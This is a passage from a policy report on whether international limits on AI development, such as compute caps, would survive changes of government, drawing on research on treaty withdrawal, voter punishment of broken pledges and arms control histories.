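These results do not flatly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Trade volume depends mostly on what companies buy and sell, and it can stay constant while policy changes. Leeds and Mattes also singled out new leaders whose supporters differed from their predecessors', while McGillivray and Smith looked at leadership change more generally. In democracies, trade policy may change when a leader with different supporters takes office, without much effect on trade volume.

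A strict limit on AI, such as a compute cap, is more like trade policy than an alliance. A compute cap would cost AI developers money every day, and they would gain as soon as a new government lifted it. Tariffs and trade agreements create winners and losers in the same way. An alliance often requires little of its members until one of them is attacked, and few companies would profit if a new government ended it. If the comparison with trade is right, the steadiness of democracies in alliances, UN votes and sanctions gives little reason to expect a compute cap to survive a change of government.

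Lighter commitments may be more like alliances. A public body that tests AI models places a relatively small burden on developers, so a new leader's supporters have less to gain by abolishing it. The comparison would also change if military and intelligence officials came to think a limit was necessary for national security, because they would have their own reasons to defend it.

Bohmelt (2019) argues in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* that a treaty is less likely to be ratified if the leader who backed it is replaced by one with different supporters. An AI treaty that takes years to ratify would face this risk before it had any legal force.

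### Leaving and coming back

Governments leave international organisations much less often than the news suggests. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, identified by searching news archives. That is three to four a year across all countries and organisations, and the paper finds no increase in recent years. News archives may miss quiet exits from obscure bodies, but probably not many exits from important ones.

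In the data, about 90 percent of threats to leave did not end in withdrawal, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see both threats and exits mainly as bargaining. For example, in 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. The United States won lower costs, and Trump dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

Countries were more likely to leave when they wanted different policies from the other members or were losing power relative to them. A declining country has reason to press its demands early, while a rising one can wait until it is stronger. By the same reasoning, a country losing its lead in AI might threaten to leave an agreement while the other members still took the threat seriously.

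Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between populism or nationalism and withdrawal from international organisations. Some populist leaders have taken their countries out, but many others have stayed in. Countries were also no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement than those with weaker enforcement. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement with inspections, but governments know the enforcement rules before they join, and those that object most may stay out or weaken the rules first.

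In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, a list that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call unprecedented. Although only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs, the long-run average of three or four exits a year is still a poor guide to what this government will do.

About half of the countries that leave an international organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, under Reagan in the 1980s, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its next withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. Changes in the organisation or in politics at home can bring a country back. This fits the idea behind leader-specific punishment that cooperation can restart once a new leader takes over.

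UNESCO could wait five years for the United States to return because its work did not depend on preventing the United States from doing something irreversible while it was away. A compute cap would depend on this, because a country that left and rejoined would keep the models it had trained while outside. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan's model assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. By then, other members would probably have raised the cap or left as well.

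For some AI commitments, a temporary exit would do less harm. A government that stopped sharing safety test results could resume later, and its partners would have lost some years of information. A lapsed agreement on emergency communication between governments would be dangerous if a crisis came during the gap, but the parties could restore it fairly quickly.

Most international organisations require a country to wait six months to a year between announcing its exit and leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the other members to use this time to negotiate. At the growth rate Gan gives, computing power would double once or twice during the wait. That is still enough time to offer concessions or prepare to do without the agreement, provided that the departing country keeps complying until it leaves.

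### What a government loses by leaving

Leaving a treaty affects a country's later relations with its treaty partners. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, collected all multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations and found 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. To study the consequences of leaving, Schmidt used the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty, because later exits could be reactions to earlier ones.

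He compared countries that belonged to the abandoned treaty with countries that did not, before and after the exit. In the following seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the country that had left. Countries outside the treaty showed no similar change. This helps rule out a new government's general loss of interest in international cooperation, which should have affected its agreements with everyone. However, a quarrel with the remaining members could have caused both the exit and the later fall in cooperation.

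The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention. After exits from security and economic treaties, it also spread to agreements on other subjects. Leaving a prominent AI agreement would probably hurt a country's relations with the other members in several areas. But 7.9 percent is a modest loss, and a government that expects AI to bring great wealth or military power could easily accept it. Schmidt counts agreements without measuring their value, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

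Seven years is also longer than an American presidential term, so some of the damage may fall on a successor who opposed the exit. That would weaken the clean slate that leader-specific punishment is supposed to give a new leader.

If only members react when a country leaves an agreement, a country that left an AI agreement between two or three powers would disappoint few partners, while one that left an agreement with a hundred members would disappoint many, though most of them might have little to offer it.

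### Easy promises and hard ones

Governments tend to avoid promises they expect to break. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, found evidence of this in alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to require members to consult each other in a crisis, instead of committing them in advance to fight. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking promises and therefore make more cautious ones.

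Democracies may keep their alliances after changes of government partly because they promise less. A new government has little reason to break an alliance that requires only consultation. So Leeds and colleagues could have found that democratic alliances survive changes of government even if democracies were no better than autocracies at keeping demanding promises.

An overall survival rate can be misleading when it combines easy and hard agreements. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of easy agreements survive a change of government but only 50 percent of hard ones do. If governments sign 90 easy agreements and 10 hard ones, about 90 percent of the total will survive. Using that overall rate to predict whether a new hard agreement will survive would greatly overestimate its chances.

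The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Negotiators may insist on a treaty, strong enforcement or a long notice period because they distrust the other side. These safeguards would then appear in the agreements most likely to fail, and a statistical study could make them look useless even if they helped. Statistical adjustments can reduce these problems only if researchers can measure how demanding and risky each agreement was at the start.

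A strict limit on AI would be an unusual kind of hard agreement. The samples contain few deep limits on a profitable technology, and even the coffee quotas are an imperfect comparison. The quotas restricted exports but raised coffee prices, so exporting countries gained as a group. An AI developer that obeyed a compute cap might gain if the cap held back its rivals, but it could not count on higher prices to make up for the models it did not build.

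Most of these studies also track membership rather than compliance. Nyarko chose duration partly because compliance is hard to define and verify, and even harder to compare between a tax treaty and a nuclear one, for example. WTO disputes come closer to measuring compliance, but a dispute arises only if someone notices a violation and wants to complain. In Rosendorff and Smith's model, a government files a complaint only if the injured industry is among its supporters and the case is worth the effort.

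A country that secretly trained models above a compute cap could be much harder to catch than one that raised a tariff, because exporters discover a tariff when they try to sell their goods.

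## Experiments and polls on whether voters punish broken commitments

Voters could help a commitment last by punishing leaders who break it. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the approval or votes that leaders lose at home when they go back on a public promise or threat. If these losses are large, foreign partners have some reason to trust a promise that no court can enforce.

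Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders tend to avoid promises they expect to break, so the largest penalties rarely appear in the record. Researchers therefore use survey experiments, in which they give randomly assigned groups different versions of a story and compare their answers.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans about a foreign country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to send troops if the attack continues, then does nothing. Approval was 16 percentage points lower in the second version, although the United States stayed out in both. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent pointed to the president's inconsistency.

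Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared this penalty with the support a president would lose by going to war. A president who expects a war to be even less popular than a broken threat will still back down. Similarly, if keeping an AI limit means slower growth or falling behind a rival, a government has to weigh voters' anger over those losses against their anger over a broken promise.

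### Promises to hold back

Tomz studied threats to act, but a limit on AI is a promise not to act. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested both kinds of commitment on 2,226 Americans recruited online, using a similar invasion story. In some versions, the president changed course without giving a reason. In others, the president cited new information about American interests, and military experts agreed.

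| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| We will send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| We will send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Breaking a threat reduced approval from 51 to 29 percent, and breaking a promise to stay out of a war reduced it from 53 to 41 percent. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021, they found a penalty only for breaking a threat. Their paper, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), reports that people were no less supportive of a president who entered a war after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent.

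The evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint is therefore weak, but it may understate the penalty for breaking an AI treaty. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", in which case sending troops later would not clearly break the promise. A treaty with a written limit and a set notice period would be harder to interpret that way.

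New information removed the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out. Its effect was even larger for presidents who dropped a threat, whose approval was 14 points higher than that of presidents who had never made one. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and expert agreement each helped on its own.

A new government that wanted to drop an AI limit could easily find new information to cite, because AI changes quickly and experts disagree about its risks. It could point to a rival's latest model or to progress in safety research. Participants in the experiment had no reason to doubt the president's information, but in real politics the opposition would dispute it. Excuses may also work less well for campaign promises. In another experiment, voters punished parties for breaking promises even when globalization had made the promised policies less feasible.

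### When the promise was someone else's

A president who breaks a predecessor's pledge can say that someone else made it. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) tested how Americans react when a president inherits a climate pledge. They asked 1,232 adults to imagine that the United States had pledged in 2025 to cut its emissions by 65 percent within ten years. The fictional President Smith, elected after the pledge, then enacted either policies that would meet the target or policies that prevented the country from meeting it.

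On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of Smith was 0.45 lower when the policies prevented the country from meeting the target. When other big emitters were also missing their targets, the drop was 0.56 among Democrats, 0.33 among independents and 0.13 among Republicans, though the sample included only 188 Republicans.

Much of this drop probably reflects opinions about climate policy, because people who want lower emissions would dislike Smith's policies even without a pledge. To separate the effect of the pledge from that of the policies, Casler and colleagues told another 2,010 people that Smith had increased support for electric cars and renewable energy. Half of them also read that these policies made the country much more likely to meet its pledge. Approval was only 0.037 higher in that half.

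Nobody in this experiment read about a broken pledge, so that small difference does not directly measure the penalty for breaking one. It could overstate how much people cared about the pledge itself, since the extra sentence also told them the policies were likely to work.

Smith inherited the pledge in every version of both stories. The results therefore show that people can disapprove of a president for abandoning a predecessor's pledge, but not whether they would disapprove more if the president had made the pledge personally.

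In *Promises or policies?*, Chaudoin used an experiment on trade agreements to separate people's reactions to a broken promise from their views on the policy that broke it. People with no opinion on trade reacted strongly to learning that a policy broke an agreement, while those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted only mildly. If AI is similar, the people most likely to punish a broken commitment as such are those who have not made up their minds about AI, and they may also be the least likely to follow news about it.

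### Votes for and against leaving

Politicians can lose approval without losing votes. Casler and colleagues asked 2,013 adults to choose between pairs of fictional presidential candidates who differed in twelve ways, including party, age and tax policy. Some candidates promised to meet the climate pledge, while others said they would miss it to keep fossil fuel energy cheap. The experiment is one of the few in which breaking a promise brings voters an obvious economic benefit.

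Candidates who would keep the pledge were chosen 53 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who would break it. Proposing to cut taxes only for people with high incomes hurt candidates much more, by 16 points. Democrats were 13 points less likely to choose a candidate who would break the pledge, while Republicans slightly preferred such a candidate.

Party loyalty limited how much rejecting the pledge hurt a candidate. In contests between the two parties, Democrats chose the Democrat 67 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge. In contests between two Democrats, rejecting the pledge lowered a candidate's support among Democratic voters by 14 points. Voters of the party that supports a climate pledge therefore provide most of its protection. They can deter their own party's next leader from dropping it, but have much less influence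 over a leader from the other party, whom most of them would never vote for.

Leaving international organisations divides Americans in a similar way. In a survey just before the 2020 election, 65 percent said the United States should probably or definitely remain in organisations that sometimes fall short. But in choices between fictional candidates, Republicans were about 5 points more likely to choose one who favoured leaving, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely and independents 4 to 5 points less likely. A Republican who promises to leave an organisation can therefore gain support within the party even if most of the country wants to stay.

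The reasons given for leaving also matter. In 2018, researchers asked 862 Americans about an economic organisation that had failed to improve trade for the United States. When the story they read included no further criticism, 12 percent wanted to leave. That rose to 25 percent when analysts in the story complained that the organisation harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Across all versions, 42 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats wanted to leave.

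In a 2020 experiment with 2,826 participants, a fictional candidate boasted of having left NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. When the candidate added that these bodies did not advance American interests, participants were about 6 percent more likely to say they would vote for the candidate, though only independents clearly changed their answers. Some participants read a much weaker reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. The argument about American interests clearly outperformed this reason on only one of four questions, so giving an excuse may matter more than what the excuse is.

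A president who wanted to leave an AI treaty could make a similar argument about American interests, perhaps by saying the treaty helped China catch up. The experiments suggest that this would persuade some independents, but that most partisans would already have a view.

### How foreign observers judge a new leader

Foreign governments also have to decide how much they can infer about a new leader from a predecessor's record. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, studied this with a story about two countries in a territorial dispute. They told 1,804 Americans whether one of the countries had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, and whether its current leader had been in charge then. The participants then estimated how likely that country was to back down this time.

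A country's reputation largely survived a change of leader. People thought Country A was 35 points more likely to stand firm if it had stood firm under a previous leader than if it had backed down. Its record mattered more if the same leader was still in office, especially if that leader had complete control over foreign policy. When leaders had complete control, the record changed people's estimates by 51 points under the same leader and 28 points under a new one. A second experiment, about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, found the same pattern with a smaller difference between old and new leaders.

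These results count against the idea, central to leader-specific punishment, that a new leader is not blamed for commitments a predecessor broke. A new American president might escape some of that blame, because presidents can leave treaties without Congress, so observers may blame an exit on the president who ordered it. But partners would also know that the next president could leave a treaty the same way.

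Lupton's *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* also describes an experiment in which a country's reputation affected how people judged its new leader. The leader's own statements and actions mattered too, so a government that wants to honour an inherited AI commitment could probably help itself by saying so early and then acting on it.

Both studies measured resolve, meaning whether a country stands firm in a dispute. A resolute country can still break its treaties. Renshon and colleagues also studied members of the American public, who may judge foreign leaders differently than diplomats with access to intelligence do.

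### Support for limits on AI

Finke thinks public support for limiting AI development is plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that there is little data for most countries. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

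The party gap there is much smaller than in the experiments on climate pledges and international organisations. If it stays small, a new president from either party might lose support by dropping AI safety rules. The gap could widen once party leaders take opposite sides, because many voters follow their party's lead on subjects they know little about.

Other polls asked about stricter limits. YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults in January 2025 for Control AI, a group that campaigns for such limits. TIME reported that 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and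 controllable, or should never build it.

Outside these two countries, polls more often ask about regulation in general. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 70 percent said AI needed regulation. People who want rules on privacy or fake videos could agree and still oppose a compute cap.

The high figures in these polls do not show that people would base their vote on the issue. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 very few named AI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the issue may now matter more to voters.

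An AI limit with broad support can still lose votes for the politicians who defend it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters support the limit and 200 want to repeal it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who promises repeal loses 16 votes and gains 20. The numbers are invented, but opponents with jobs or investments at stake could well care more than most supporters.

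Experiments also exaggerate voters' attention, because every participant reads a short, clear account of the promise and how the president broke it. If only a fifth of voters heard about a real breach, a 6-point loss among them would be a 1.2-point loss overall. Snyder and Borghard examined real international crises and argue that there is little evidence that audience costs work as the theory predicts.

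Voters might be especially likely to miss a breach of an AI commitment. Most could understand that a president had sent troops after promising not to, but few would notice if officials stopped inspecting data centres or left a compute threshold out of date. A government would probably lose less support by neglecting a commitment in these ways than by formally withdrawing from it, unless journalists or the opposition drew attention to the neglect.

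## Arms control treaties across changes of government

Presidents, senators and weapons laboratories made most of the big arms control decisions of the past half century, and voters had little direct say. The results varied widely. One American promise with almost no legal force has lasted since 1992, while another ended under the first president to inherit it.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002

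In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against long-range missiles. If neither side could block a nuclear strike, neither would need more missiles to get through the other's defences. Each could still defend two small sites, a limit they cut to one in 1974. The United States lost little at first, because its only site, in North Dakota, could not have stopped a large attack, and Congress voted to close it within months of its opening in 1975.

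By the late 1990s more people stood to gain from ending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Boeing, Raytheon and other contractors could expect larger orders without it, and Republicans had campaigned for a national missile defence since Ronald Reagan's presidency. North Korea strengthened the case for one when it fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. The next year the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill to deploy a national defence as soon as technology allowed, so most Democrats also backed a system that the treaty prohibited.

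The five presidents after Richard Nixon kept the treaty. When the Reagan administration announced its looser reading in 1985, Congress refused to pay for tests that the older reading ruled out, and Bill Clinton's administration returned to the older reading in 1993. On the Soviet side, a change of leader improved compliance. The Soviet Union had begun building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, it admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down.

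The treaty had no end date. Either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. In a public statement that Finke quotes, he said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile states.

Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to do the United States little harm at the time. Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads with Bush three weeks before the exit took effect. Russia did abandon START II, an earlier treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018, nine years after Bush left office, Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them.

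### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2018

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and accepted close inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the United States lifted most of the sanctions it had used to keep foreign banks and companies out of Iran. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China also took part.

Few American companies had a reason to defend the Iran nuclear deal, because the United States kept most of its own ban on trade with Iran. Boeing was an exception, having agreed to sell 80 airliners to Iran's national airline, and it lost the sale when Donald Trump withdrew from the deal. The opponents, mainly Republicans and pro-Israel groups, had more to gain politically than financially. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal from the start, and it went ahead after Senate Democrats blocked a vote against it.

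The American government first changed hands under the deal in January 2017. Because the deal was a political commitment, the United States could leave without notice. The deal was also unusually easy to end because Congress had never repealed the sanctions laws. Presidents suspended them with waivers that lasted a few months each, so the next president only had to stop signing the waivers. Trump did so in May 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists the administration's complaints that the deal was too weak on Iran's nuclear work and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts.

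Iran kept complying at first, according to IAEA reports, and then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. Starting in 2021, Joe Biden tried to revive the deal. Because the United States had left in 2018, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials replied that they could not give one. The talks also had other problems.

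Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and its highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

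A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran called for Iran to at least dilute this uranium. The United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The next president would have been as free to reimpose them as Trump was in 2018. In early December, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

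### The nuclear test moratorium, since 1992

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then passed a nine-month pause on testing, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed into law. President Clinton extended the pause and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

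A 1992 act banned American nuclear tests after September 1996, but only until another country carried one out. India and Pakistan both did in 1998, which ended the ban, but the United States did not resume testing. Since then the moratorium has depended mainly on each president's choice. George W. Bush kept it even though he opposed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and every president after him has kept it too.

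Scientists at the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, had the most obvious interest in testing. The government gave them other work through the stockpile stewardship programme, which began in the mid-1990s and in which they check ageing warheads without exploding them. They simulate nuclear explosions on some of the world's fastest computers and use large lasers to recreate the conditions inside a bomb. In tunnels in Nevada, they detonate chemical explosives around amounts of plutonium too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the laboratories' directors report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether they need a test to be sure.

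Clinton promised the stewardship programme about $4.5 billion a year. By 2024 the government's budget for nuclear weapons work was about $19 billion, though much of that pays for refurbishing warheads and rebuilding factories. So although the laboratories had to give up nuclear testing, they gained money and equipment. Even so, their directors told senators in 1999 that they could not yet be certain stewardship would permanently replace testing, which helped the treaty's opponents.

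Private companies now have a stake as well. A start-up is building a fusion facility in Albuquerque that will expose weapons parts to stresses like those of a nuclear blast, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by nuclear-news as *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). The facility could also help show that new warhead designs work. The moratorium has probably lasted partly because it lets the United States keep improving its weapons as long as it does not explode them.

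The United States also has more to lose than its rivals if every country resumes nuclear testing. It carried out over half of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions to date. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would respond to an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up.

The moratorium has no exit terms, and a president could end it with an announcement. Preparing a test would take longer: government estimates have put a simple underground explosion at six to ten months and one with full scientific instruments at two to three years. This delay works a little like a notice period, since other countries' satellites would probably detect the preparations, and a test ordered late in a presidential term might be left to the next president. The need for preparation also means that, unlike the Iran deal, the moratorium continues if a new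 president does nothing.

Trump came closest to ending the US moratorium on nuclear explosive testing in October 2025, when he said that other countries were testing and told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Days later, the energy secretary said the planned tests would be non-explosive.

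A year later, the United States had still not exploded a nuclear weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons programme, announced an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

The United States has accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020, but Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic evidence inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force. It is not, because it still needs ratification by the United States and eight other countries, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 may therefore still give a future president a reason to test, by leaving nobody able to settle the accusation.

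### The Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The United States gave up little by joining, because a 1985 law already required the army to destroy most of its stockpile, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush had renounced using chemical weapons, even in retaliation.

Hardly anyone in the United States stood to gain from staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that do not join, and the chemical industry estimated that this could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. Its trade association had also helped to develop inspection rules that would protect commercial secrets. When Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, fought the convention, its supporters could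 answer that the companies facing inspection wanted it. The Republican-controlled Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, under a Democratic president.

The American presidency has since changed hands five times, and no president has tried to leave the convention. A member may leave with 90 days' notice, on grounds like those in the missile defence treaty, but leaving would expose the industry to the trade losses it feared in 1997. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. A 1998 US law also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

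Syria's record was much worse. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, hid part of its arsenal and used nerve gas again in 2017, and the other members suspended some of its rights. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in and promised to destroy what was left. As with Gorbachev and the radar, new leaders found it easier to admit a breach their predecessors had started.

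### New START, 2011–2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. They could inspect each other's bases and had to exchange data on their forces. Some American strategists wanted to end the treaty so that the country could deploy enough warheads to deter Russia and China together. Weapons makers had less reason to oppose it because they had plenty of work while it was in force. To win Republican votes for the treaty in the Senate, Barack Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

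The United States and Russia could each withdraw from New START with three months' notice, but neither did. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five. Trump's first administration did not extend it while pressing for a broader deal that would include China. Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty would have expired, and agreed with Putin to extend it for the full five years. If the treaty had been due to expire a month earlier, it would probably have ended before Biden took office.

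The treaty then eroded under the same two presidents who had extended it. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, with Putin citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would respect the warhead limits, but neither could properly check whether the other was doing so, as Wasil and colleagues note. By February 2026 the only legal way to continue was a new treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

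Nothing has replaced it. Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, but China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In November 2026 the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A smaller step may come first. Atwood and Winkie report that the United States and China are discussing visits to some of each other's nuclear sites (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

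Members of the coffee agreements kept renewing them, but by 2026 the United States and Russia no longer agreed on which countries an arms control treaty should include.

### The treaty that lasted while the Soviet Union broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members and has been in force since 1975, longer than any other agreement covered here. Any member may leave with three months' notice, but Finke finds that none ever has.

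Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked on the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check their account. The West learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the programme had continued under four Soviet leaders.

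Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar but kept the Soviet biological weapons programme. American satellites had photographed the radar, so keeping it caused him diplomatic problems. The biological programme caused him none until a defector exposed it.

### What best explains survival

| Commitment | Legal form for the US | Verification | Industry at home | Military demand for what was given up | Result |
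|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | Satellites | Contractors gained from exit | Low, later high | US exit after 30 years |
| Iran deal | Political commitment | Very strong | Little at stake | Not applicable (sanctions) | US exit after 3 years |
| Test moratorium | Presidential policy | Remote sensors | Laboratories funded to work without tests | Low | Still holding after 34 years |
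| Chemical weapons | Article II treaty | Strong | Companies in favour | Low | In force; Syria violated it |
| New START | Article II treaty | Strong until 2020 | Work with or without it | Rising | Expired after 15 years |
| Biological weapons | Article II treaty | None | Companies wary of inspection | Low in the US, high in the USSR | In force; Soviet Union violated it |

Legal form explains little about which commitments survived. Two of the four Article II treaties ended, and the moratorium has outlasted both. The legal details did affect how quickly a commitment could end and whether a new president had to act to keep it, and the Iran deal was weak in both respects.

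Verification is better at explaining why states comply with a treaty than why they leave it. The Iran deal had some of the toughest inspections ever negotiated, but they did not keep the United States from leaving. Inspections do make it much harder to cheat in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines three types of nuclear treaty and concludes that the strongest widely used verification system for each has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors did fail.

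Industry support could help explain the two clearest American successes, on chemical weapons and nuclear testing. It probably mattered most in getting the Senate to approve the chemical convention. Its effect on whether the commitments survived is hard to isolate, because the armed forces also had little desire for chemical weapons or new tests. The biological convention lasted without such support. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying it partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information.

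Of the possible explanations for why some treaties last, weak military demand for the restricted weapons fits these cases best. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted while missile defences hardly worked and ended once American leaders thought they were both useful and feasible. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a closer comparison because both superpowers accepted the same text without inspections. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when American officials thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, but the Soviet leadership still wanted them and violated the convention.

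This explanation is circular if the only evidence of weak military demand is that a country kept its promise. Several of these cases have earlier evidence. Congress closed the North Dakota site decades before the exit, and the army had orders to destroy its chemical weapons before the convention existed. But military demand cannot explain the US exit from the Iran deal, because the United States had given up sanctions, not a weapon. Party politics explains that exit better.

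Party alone does not explain the rest. Republican presidents made both American exits in the table, but each also kept other commitments. George W. Bush left the missile defence treaty but kept the test moratorium and the chemical convention, and Trump left the Iran deal but stayed in the chemical convention. This suggests that the content of the commitments mattered.

Six cases cannot settle much more than that. Even if each of the four explanations had only two possible values, there would be sixteen combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The cases are also not independent, because most of them involve the same few presidents and the same rivalry with Moscow. They can rule out simple claims, such as that a treaty is always safer than a policy, but they are weak evidence of how much each cause contributes.

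If military demand is the best guide to a treaty's prospects, a strict limit on AI would start with worse prospects than the bans on chemical and biological weapons did. Armed forces already want advanced AI, and so do companies with no interest in weapons. Agreements are also harder to maintain when more actors can get the technology, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out.

A government could try to copy stockpile stewardship by paying AI developers to do safety research instead of training larger models, but this would be far more expensive. The weapons laboratories work mainly for the government, so it could make up for the work it took away. AI developers sell to the public and to businesses worldwide, so the government would have to replace the income they expect from more powerful models.

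## Limits on profitable industries and whether they lasted

Governments limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) even though their makers, too, sold worldwide. CFCs cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. They also destroyed ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve CFC production, and later amendments ended production almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and none has left.

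### How DuPont came to support a ban

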